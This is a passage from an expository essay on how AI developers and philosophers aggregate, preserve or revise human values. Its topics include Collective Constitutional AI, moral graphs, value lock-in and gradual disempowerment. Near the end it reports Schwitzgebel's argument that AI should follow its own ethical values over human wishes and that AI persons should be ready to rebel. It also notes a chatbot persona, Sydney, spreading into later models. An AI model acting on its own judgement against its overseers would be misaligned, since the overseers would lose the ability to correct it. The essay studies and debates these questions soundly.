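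Nash's rule has a further weakness, even among people who are happy to bargain. Suppose two groups are dividing 12 fields, and each values every field equally. If neither gets anything without an agreement, the product of their gains is largest when they take 6 each. But if one group could seize 4 fields by force and leave the other with none, the rule gives it 8. The stronger group gets more only because of what it could take without a deal. To prevent this, the groups would first have to agree on what each is entitled to, which is a question of justice that bargaining can't settle.

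### Can values be scores at all?

Tasioulas would object to the table itself. He criticises the view, which he attributes to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that the right action is whatever best fulfils human preferences overall. He asks why, on this view, the Romans shouldn't have fed Christians to lions if enough spectators enjoyed it. Suppose a victim loses 1,000 and each of 50,000 spectators gains 0.1. The total rises by 4,000, but most people think the victim had a right that no amount of entertainment could outweigh.

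Under Nash's rule, no deal may leave a party worse off than having no agreement, so the rule would protect this victim if he would be safe without one. It would protect him much less if he were already in the arena. The rule also does not address Tasioulas's complaint that preferences may be prejudiced, misinformed or shaped by oppression. If some of Group 2 want AI rule because they expect it to keep a minority down, that malice is counted in the 10.

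Tasioulas also argues that values are plural and often have no common measure. Teaching may suit someone better than surgery even if no single career is best for her overall. If he is right, Group 3 may be unable to say whether Z deserves a 3 or a 5, and a 19 to 18 victory means very little. But he accepts that some choices are worse than others. Without exact scores, the groups might still agree to rule out X and Y because each leaves somebody with nothing.

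Tasioulas also cares how people reach decisions. He thinks a patient may not care whether a human or a machine diagnoses her cancer, as long as the diagnosis is accurate. But he thinks a defendant loses something if a robot sentences him, even if the sentence is fairer, because citizens no longer answer to one another. A defender of scoring could reply that people can give low scores to procedures they dislike, but this doesn't help if someone has altered their preferences. Tasioulas imagines a government that puts a happiness drug in the water supply. The drugged citizens might give Y a 10, even though they would have lost the active part in their own lives that he thinks well-being requires.

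His objections count more against using preferences as the final standard than against having a rule for combining values. He wants citizens to take part in democratic decisions about AI, and when they disagree, they will still need a rule for counting their votes.

### Letting the public write the rules

AI companies have tried several ways of combining people's values, mostly without asking for scores. One builds on Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model judges responses by a written list of principles and developers use its judgements to train a chatbot. Developers usually write the list, but in 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked the public to write one.

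For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region. They screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. The participants cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online platform where people add statements and vote on one another's. The researchers cut the 1,127 statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and requests that this kind of training couldn't meet, such as having the AI report illegal activity.

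The researchers chose between the remaining statements using a rule similar to Nash's product. Software sorted participants into two opinion groups by how they had voted. The researchers then scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. A statement needed a score of about 0.723 to be included, so even one that everyone in one group supported also needed the support of about 72% of the other. Suppose one group is twice as large as the other, and 95% of the large group and 45% of the small one agree with a statement. The statement has the support of 78% of all participants but scores only 0.43, so it is excluded.

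*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls this process a kind of majority rule. That description is too strong for disagreements between the two opinion groups, because the smaller group can block a statement, but it fits people who are too few to form their own group. If 3% of each group believe that an AI must never discuss scripture, their votes hardly affect the product. The rule also doesn't measure how strongly they believe it, because a refusal on principle and a mild dislike both count as "disagree".

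The final list had 75 principles and shared about half its ideas with Anthropic's own list. It emphasised impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities more than Anthropic's did. One principle favours responses "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans". Group 1 would approve of this principle, although it applies to a chatbot's responses and not to who governs a country.

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did equally well at language and mathematics, and the one with the public's constitution showed less social bias on all nine measures. But its answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans' political opinions, across the whole spectrum. The researchers think this is because the model, which the public had wanted to be impartial, more often declined to give an opinion.

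Huang and colleagues did not solve the hardest problem, which is what to do when principles conflict. One of the public's principles is to prefer answers "without filter" and another is to prefer the least harmful answer, and they left the model to decide between them. They also had no direct test of whether the model followed its constitution.

The experiment had a small effect on Anthropic's products. When the company released its Claude 3 models in 2024, it said it had added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights. Outside experts in fields such as law, psychology and philosophy helped with the much longer constitution of January 2026, according to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*.

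### Asking which value is wiser

Klingefjord and colleagues think that voting and averaging lose too much information. People live in different circumstances and learn from experience, so the most popular value may not be the best one for a particular situation. Bargaining can account for what each person would accept, but they doubt it could work for millions of people. They propose a "moral graph", a map of which values people consider wiser than others in a given situation.

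Their 500 American participants each chose one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot. A Christian girl asks what to do about a possible abortion, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, and someone asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. GPT-4 interviewed each participant about what the chatbot should consider. If people gave slogans, it asked about choices they had made themselves and what they had focused on when making them. It then summarised each participant's answer on a card, and 97% of participants ended up with a card.

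GPT-4 also wrote stories about people who moved from one of these values to another. Participants said whether the person in each story had become wiser, and if a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. They ranked the values with PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages. If people think A is wiser than B, and D is wiser than A, then the judgement that A is wiser than B also raises D's score. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle like the one in the voting example.

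This ranking may let relevant experience count for more. On the abortion question, a value called "Informed Autonomy", which came from a woman who had considered an abortion, rose in the ranking as more people took part, but fell slightly in a simple vote count. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one value on one question.

The process works less well for people who refuse to trade their values. A participant who began with "Abortion is murder" could still get a card, perhaps about helping the girl find more experienced people in her life. He may sincerely value that and still believe that abortion kills someone. The interview changes the subject from what must never happen to how to give good advice, where agreement is easier. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that many conflicts disappear in this way because slogans aren't really values. They left out the conflicts that remained,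 about 4% of cases, which the model would handle at its own discretion. People with sacred values may care most about those cases.

GPT-4 could also have influenced the result, because it wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. The researchers acknowledge this risk. OpenAI funded the first run, according to the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, but the study left training for later work and did not change any model.

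### OpenAI's consultation and newer trials

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI consulted roughly 1,000 people in 19 countries about its Model Spec. All of them could read English, and about a third lived in the United States. Each person ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 difficult prompts and explained their choices. OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time.

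The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Some participants wanted a different rule from OpenAI's, and some disagreed with one another. OpenAI concentrated on preferences that participants shared and left disagreements between them for future research, so it had no rule for cases where they shared no preference.

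Staff and AI models turned the rankings into proposals. The participants never saw the final versions, so they couldn't say whether OpenAI had understood them. They also judged each prompt separately, so someone could approve of erotica without having to consider how to keep it from children. The consultation changed the Model Spec, which guides OpenAI's training, but unlike Anthropic, OpenAI did not compare models trained with and without the changes.

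In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) collected the reasons behind people's rankings of responses to contested prompts and turned them into explicit criteria. These criteria predicted rankings not used to create them and revealed differences between models in the GPT-5 family. Knowing people's reasons could help distinguish a refusal to trade a value from a mild preference, since two people who rank a response last may have very different objections to it.

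Another approach is to change whose ratings count in training. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) adjusts ratings from PRISM to match the American adult population. Sortition means choosing people by lot, as courts do for juries. The researchers tested small models on 3,000 questions, 40 for each of the public's 75 principles from 2023. Better sampling can correct for a group having too few raters, but it can't show what to do when a well-represented group refuses to trade a value.

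### Moral trade

People who disagree about values can sometimes make a deal that both think improves the world. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this moral trade. In his example, one friend gives money to fight poverty and another is a vegetarian. The first agrees to stop eating meat if the second starts giving to the poor.

Suppose Group 1 would lose 9 points if AI replaced judges but only 2 if it replaced tutors, while Group 2 would lose 9 without AI tutors and only 2 without AI judges. They could agree to keep human judges and allow AI tutors, so each would lose only 2 and neither would have to change its mind. The deal works because the groups care most about different things. If both cared most about judges and wanted opposite things, they would have much less to exchange.

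A sacred value doesn't always rule out such a deal. Someone who would never trade away her objection to AI judges may still give way on AI tutors to protect it.

Moral trade also needs trust. The friend who stops eating meat might have been about to stop anyway, in which case the vegetarian has given something up for nothing. More seriously, some people may threaten to do harm so that others will offer them something not to. A company could announce plans to build a million suffering minds, then offer to cancel the project in return for looser regulation. Traders would need to agree that nobody can be rewarded for dropping a threat, and this again depends on what each party is entitled to do without a deal. Even an honest trade can harm those who have no part in it, such as animals.

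### Giving each way of life its own place

Z lets regions differ, so no single answer is needed. If advanced AI makes the world much richer, dividing resources could require less sacrifice than it does now. Suppose a traditional community needs only 1% of the available land and energy to live exactly as it wants, which it scores at 10. Another group wants to expand as far as possible and scores 10 if it gets everything. Giving the community its 1% leaves the expansionists with a score of 9.9. The sum, the product and the worst-off rule all favour this division. If both groups wanted as much as possible, every division would have the same sum, while the product rule would give them half each.

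Forethought's idea is a division of this kind, in which humans could keep our part of space while AI systems used distant regions. A division can also be made within one product. Victor and Bélisle-Pipon describe a navigation aid for people with dementia, which could have one setting for users who put safety first and another for those who put autonomy first.

But some values concern what happens everywhere. Someone who thinks it is wrong to create minds that suffer will still object if it happens in another region. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues surveyed opponents of AI, most of whom thought this way about the uses they opposed and might well give Z a 0. Regions can also affect one another. If an AI system built in one region can escape into the next, people in the second region haven't really been free to choose.

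Dividing territory can also create minorities within each part. In 1555 the Peace of Augsburg let princes of the Holy Roman Empire choose Catholicism or Lutheranism for their lands. Subjects who disagreed could sell their property and leave. The settlement kept an uneasy peace for decades, but it excluded Calvinists, and those who left lost their homes because of their ruler's choice.

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas argues that communities may live by their own rules, even illiberal ones, as long as members are free to leave. Susan Moller Okin replied that those who most need to leave are often the least able to. If a woman has little schooling, owns nothing and would lose her children by leaving, she has the right to go but little ability to use it. To make leaving a real option, outsiders would have to make sure that she knew about other places, had money for the journey and could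 expect one of those places to take her in. In a region run by AI, they would also have to check that the system wasn't quietly persuading dissenters to stay.

Children can't leave at all, and communities often preserve their way of life by raising them in it. In 1972 the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, about two years earlier than Wisconsin law allowed. Justice William Douglas objected that the Court should also have asked the children, since one of them might want to be a pianist or an astronaut.

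If regions choose differently about AI, some children will want or need something their region has ruled out. A fifteen-year-old may want to choose her own occupation but live where an AI assigns everyone's. Another may live where people reject AI and have a disease that an AI across the border could diagnose. Courts in several countries let an adult Jehovah's Witness refuse a blood transfusion but can order one for a child whose life depends on it. The regions would need a common court with similar powers to protect children, and they would have to agree on whether its judges could be machines.

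## Can values be preserved without being fixed for ever?

If the rulers of Europe in 1726 had owned machines that could keep their laws and moral beliefs in force for ever, they would have kept slavery. British ships were carrying thousands of enslaved Africans across the Atlantic every year, and the Church of England's missionary society owned sugar plantations in Barbados and the people enslaved on them. Four Quaker settlers in Pennsylvania had written a protest against slavery in 1688, but their fellow Quakers set it aside. Enslaved people objected from the start, but nobody in power would have asked them which values to protect.

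Protecting today's values may entrench today's errors, which is a reason to leave values open to change. But good values may then erode. Slavery had almost disappeared from England by about 1200, and English colonists took it up again in the seventeenth century, when sugar and tobacco made it profitable.

The harm a permanent value does depends partly on how specific it is. British abolitionists appealed to Christianity and to English liberty, which most slave traders also claimed to believe in. A permanent ruling in 1726 on who was entitled to liberty would have done a great deal of harm, whereas a permanent commitment to liberty itself might have done little.

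### How AI could make values permanent

Politicians have tried to make slavery permanent. In March 1861 the US Congress approved a constitutional amendment that would have barred any later amendment giving Congress the power to abolish slavery in the states. The Civil War began the next month, and too few states ratified it. Even a ratified amendment would have depended on judges, officials and soldiers to enforce it, and they might have changed their minds or lost a war.

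Even a dictator needs supporters to run the state and put down revolts, and they can abandon him. AI could remove much of this dependence by replacing soldiers and officials with obedient machines, as MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) explain in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. AI surveillance and lie detection could also expose dissenters before they organised. Governments would have respectable reasons to build these tools, such as catching terrorists or people plotting a coup.

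A regime also has to keep its aims from changing as new officials replace old ones. Constitutions and scriptures last for centuries partly because people can copy them exactly, but each generation interprets them differently. A regime with a loyal AI model could store the model that interprets the text along with the text itself, and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies of that model.

Suppose each generation of human officials has a 90% chance of keeping the founders' aims. The aims then have about a 35% chance (0.9<sup>10</sup>) of surviving ten generations and about a 4% chance of surviving thirty. If stored models cut the chance of a change to one in 100,000 per generation, the aims have a 99.97% chance of surviving thirty generations.

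MacAskill and Moorhouse describe other routes to lock-in that need no dictator. Two countries could have machines enforce a treaty indefinitely, even if both came to regret it. Religious believers might alter their own minds, or their children's, so that none of them could lose their faith. A world government might write a constitution with no foreign rival left to challenge it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), an earlier paper by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AGI would make it feasible for institutions to pursue almost any set of values for millions of years.

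All this assumes that someone can get the values into the machines. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that most human values are implicit, so nobody can write a complete list. King Midas, for example, asked for gold without specifying that he also wanted to be able to eat. Locking in a written list would also make its omissions permanent. Heylighen thinks language models avoid part of this problem because they absorb implicit values from human writing, but a model trained on the writing of 1726 would also have absorbed defences of slavery from that time.

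He also argues that language models have no drive to survive or dominate, and so won't try to take power. Even if he is right, lock-in could still happen, because a regime needs only machines that obey it.

### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose control of the future even if every AI system does what its owner asks. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts with why economies, states and cultures serve people. One reason is deliberate pressure, such as votes, strikes and boycotts. Another is that these systems need people. A café serves a customer because she has money, and she usually has money because somebody needs her work. In the United States, pay for labour has been about 60% of national output for over a century.

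Suppose AI becomes cheaper and better than workers at most jobs. Firms that keep their staff would lose business to firms that replace them with AI. Young people would stop training for work they expect to disappear, making the remaining employers more dependent on AI. As wages shrink, households would have less to spend, and businesses would have less reason to supply what households want.

The government now gets most of its taxes from AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and can more easily ignore its citizens. The government no longer needs an educated workforce to raise revenue. With automated police and soldiers, it has less to fear from protests and fewer officers who might refuse an order. Elections may continue, but ministers rely on AI to draft laws and interpret existing ones.

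Culture has depended on people in a similar way. A belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. If AI systems come to write, recommend and read most of what circulates, a belief could spread without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give a mostly harmless early example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes became a moody, hostile character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations and journalists wrote about them, so Sydney entered the training data of later models. Some other companies' models could then take on the same character after a few lines of prompting.

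Trying to fix one of these problems can make another worse. Citizens might ask the state to tax AI and pay everyone an income. This would replace their wages but leave them dependent on a state that no longer needed them.

Life might still be comfortable in the milder version of this future, which Kulveit and colleagues compare to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America. Artists in those cultures have better tools and wider audiences than before, but their communities have little influence over the states around them. In the severe version, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

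The history of slavery complicates the idea that people are safer when they are needed. Planters needed enslaved workers and controlled them with whips and patrols. Being needed helps most when people can withhold what others want from them. Enslaved people in Saint-Domingue did this in 1791, when they began the revolt that led to an independent Haiti. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that societies run by humans have done abhorrent things, and claim only that these societies had limits AI could remove. But even with those limits, people could remain enslaved for generations.

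In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) instead objects that the scenario assumes feedback can only make matters worse, as if people would watch their own decline without fighting it. People act on what they expect, which is why a rumour can ruin a sound bank. He therefore thinks serious conflict may begin before AI is powerful enough to displace everyone. Most Americans in the Blue Rose poll said they would stop AI from advancing, so resistance is plausible.

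Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance but think those who resist will lose out to those who don't. Who is right may depend on timing, because a general strike works only while employers still need workers.

### What AI suggestions do to an essay about Diwali

AI can affect a culture long before it replaces anyone's job. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write short pieces in English describing their favourite food, public figure and festival, and to write an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Randomly chosen participants saw suggestions of up to ten words from OpenAI's GPT-4o as they typed, and could accept one by pressing a key.

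The researchers measured how similar the Indian and American texts were, with 1 as the highest possible score. The average rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it. To see how much each group's writing had shifted, they compared writers who had used AI with writers from the other country who had not. Using AI moved Indians' writing towards Americans' natural style by 0.22 standard deviations, and Americans' writing towards Indians' natural style by 0.12.

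They also trained software to guess each writer's country. It was right 90.6% of the time when people wrote without AI and 83.5% when they wrote with it. For the emails, which mentioned no festivals or dishes that could reveal the writer's country, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, not far above chance.

GPT-4o's first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi, and for a festival it was always Christmas. Indians writing about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. With AI, they wrote more about sweets, gifts and family gatherings. But they seldom changed their choice of festival. Three of the 24 Indians who wrote without AI chose Christmas, as did five of the 36 who wrote with it.

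The statistics make the rise in similarity look more certain than it is. The researchers compared every Indian text with every American text on the same topic, which gave 2,784 comparisons for the writers without AI. But those comparisons came from only 53 people, so they aren't independent. The participants also earned a flat fee of $2, so they had a reason to accept whatever was quickest.

People can write blandly about Diwali for strangers and still value it just as much. An experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, which Agarwal and colleagues cite, comes closer to measuring values. It found that people who wrote with an opinionated language model shifted their own views towards the model's. To show that a culture is eroding, researchers would need to follow writers for years as they used models newer than GPT-4o, and ask whether they endorsed the changes. Asking would help distinguish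 an Indian writer who came to prefer Christmas after thinking about it from one who stopped mentioning Laxmi, perhaps without noticing, because the software never suggested her.

### Hanson's worry about cultural drift

Robin Hanson thinks cultures were already drifting in harmful directions before chatbots. He argues that there used to be many small cultures, and those with harmful customs tended to starve, lose wars or copy their neighbours. Now there are a few very large ones, whose elites have similar outlooks. Peace and wealth let harmful customs survive longer, and values change faster than they used to. He sees falling birth rates as a leading symptom.

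Kulveit and colleagues rely on a similar mechanism when they say ruinous beliefs used to disappear along with their followers. They fear that AI will break this mechanism, while Hanson thinks it has already weakened.

A custom can help a society last without being good. Societies with slaves lasted for centuries, and a slave society with a high birth rate would pass Hanson's test. He could reply that a good value is no use once everyone who holds it has died out. That makes survival a minimum requirement, but people would still need another standard for choosing between the values that can survive.

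### Settling values before acting on them

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord proposes a long reflection, a period in which humanity, safe from catastrophe, settles its values before taking irreversible steps. People would still work and raise families during this time. Ten thousand years of reflection would take up only a thousandth of one percent of a billion-year future. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill doubts that a full long reflection will happen but treats it as an ideal to approximate.

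The pace of change could make even an approximation difficult. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. They imagine the twentieth century at that speed, with the Cuban missile crisis lasting 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed a one-day deadline would have led to a much riskier choice.

It is also unclear who would govern the reflection. Somebody would have to stop every country, company and sect from settling other star systems or creating new kinds of mind, perhaps for centuries. That would take worldwide surveillance and force, which could also be used for lock-in, and the people in charge could keep prolonging the reflection by saying humanity wasn't ready. Hanson opposes the long reflection partly because he distrusts a world government strong enough to carry it out.

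Waiting also harms some people more than others. If a society in 1726 had delayed abolition to think about it, people would have remained enslaved in the meantime. Ord's proposal doesn't require that delay, because it postpones only irreversible steps, and freeing people isn't one. But the reflecting society would still need a way to tell urgent reforms from irreversible ones, and slaveholders would have called abolition irreversible.

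People might also still disagree at the end, and the same doubt applies to coherent extrapolated volition. They would then have to bargain, and the groups that had gained power during the wait would have the advantage. Agreement wouldn't prove much if everyone had been consulting the same AI adviser, because their views could have converged without anyone being persuaded by argument, much as the essays about Diwali became more like the American ones.

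### Keeping power and cultures plural

People could try to stop any one group from deciding for everyone, instead of waiting for agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse want to spread data centres and the computer chip supply chain across democratic countries, and to keep the best AI available to many parties. They also want countries to agree on rules for space before one of them can seize most of its resources.

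Divided power helped to end slavery. Vermont banned adult slavery in its constitution of 1777, enslaved people in Haiti freed themselves, and Britain passed its abolition act in 1833. A single government ruling the Atlantic world might have suppressed all of these movements. But divided power also let Brazil keep slavery until 1888.

Dividing power makes it harder to lock in one set of values, but competition between independent powers can also erode good values. If one country protects AI systems that may be conscious and another works them without limit, the second may grow faster, and the first may then feel pressure to drop its protections. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that such races can reward the least scrupulous.

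A few shared rules could reduce this problem without a world government. After Britain banned its own slave trade in 1807, it sent warships to stop slavers off West Africa and pressed other countries into treaties against the trade. Those countries remained independent in most other respects, although they signed partly because of Britain's power over them.

### Preserving the ability to change

Societies could also focus on preserving their ability to revise their values, rather than on preserving particular values. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This includes being able to set new goals later. Under lock-in, people can no longer change the goals. Under gradual disempowerment, they may still choose goals but can't achieve them. Chin and colleagues add that people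 can lose control without any AI gaining it.

To keep this ability, a society would need free speech, honest records and a way to remove its rulers. It would also need AI systems that accept new instructions after a legitimate change of government. But a majority might vote to abolish these protections, so preventing a more complete lock-in may require locking in some institutions. MacAskill calls this the lock-in paradox. Germany's constitution, for example, forbids amendments that would abolish its basic principles of human dignity and democracy.

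Permanent protections are risky because the people who write them may be wrong, but some protections can expire. The US Constitution stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and forbade amendments to that clause until then. Congress's ban took effect on the first day it could. A treaty that machines enforce could likewise lapse unless each generation renewed it, though the machines would have to be built to let it lapse.

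A society that is free to revise its values can still give up the work, human contact or independent thought that people told pollsters they care about. Some choices also become hard to reverse even when nobody forbids reversing them. If nobody in the coastal village can build a boat by hand any more, the villagers can vote to revive the craft but have no one to teach it. A few working boatbuilders would keep that choice open, even for villagers who don't accept Cohen's conservatism about value.

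People with sacred values may want more than this. Someone who believes human life is inviolable doesn't want its protection to depend on the next vote. A society could make such a rule very hard to change, but the harder it is to change, the more the society has to trust that the rule is right.

### Should AI share our values or have good ones?

A society that can revise its values still has to decide which ones to give its AI systems. In *Against the "Value Alignment" of Future Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that AI values shouldn't simply match human ones. People are often prejudiced and spiteful, and have supported terrible leaders, so a superintelligence that shared human values could be a fascist. He would rather it had ethically good values and followed them when they conflicted with what people want. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*,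 Dale and Saad also doubt that human preferences are the right target, pointing out that some humans are sadists.

The obvious objection is that someone must judge which values are good. If developers do it, the AI gets the developers' own values, labelled as good ones. Schwitzgebel concedes that people won't settle what is ethically best before they build superintelligence. He considers a compromise between competing worldviews, but notes that it might look much like the average of human values he wanted to avoid.

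Schwitzgebel suggests giving AI systems some freedom to develop their own values, as parents should with children. Suppose parents could press a button that guaranteed their child would never leave their religion or change political sides. He thinks pressing it would violate the child's autonomy. He thinks it would also prevent moral progress, because each generation tends to keep its elders' insights and slowly correct their mistakes.

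People disagree about whether values tend to improve. MacAskill argues that the abolition of slavery was not inevitable and depended on particular campaigners. Universal human rights and fascism both spread in the twentieth century. Even if values changed at random, people looking back would see their ancestors' beliefs gradually becoming more like their own, and might mistake that for progress. The case for abolition doesn't depend on this kind of hindsight, because enslaved people said at the time that slavery was terrible for them.

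The comparison with children also has limits. A child grows up among people who can argue with her, and if she adopts a cruel philosophy, she is one person with one vote. A superintelligence could run as millions of copies and act on its mistakes before anyone had time to object.

Schwitzgebel's *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)* (2025) makes a narrower claim about AI systems with moral standing similar to a human's. He thinks persons with self-respect should be ready to rebel if others oppress them badly enough. Designing a class of such persons to serve us happily would, in his view, be the ethical equivalent of creating masters and slaves. If he is right, permanently loyal AI could repeat the error of 1726. His argument doesn't apply to machines that aren't persons, but as long as people can't tell which machines are persons, they have a reason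 not to make any machine that might be one permanently obedient.

An AI built in 1726 to share its makers' values would have helped them catch people who escaped slavery. One built to have good values, as most leading clergymen then understood them, might have done the same. One that was free to develop its own values might have come to oppose slavery, or might have developed worse values. Its makers could not have told whether its values were better or worse than theirs by checking its conclusions against their own beliefs, but they could have considered its arguments and asked enslaved people whether its claims about their lives were true. They would have had good reason to let it disagree with them openly before they let it act on its own judgement.
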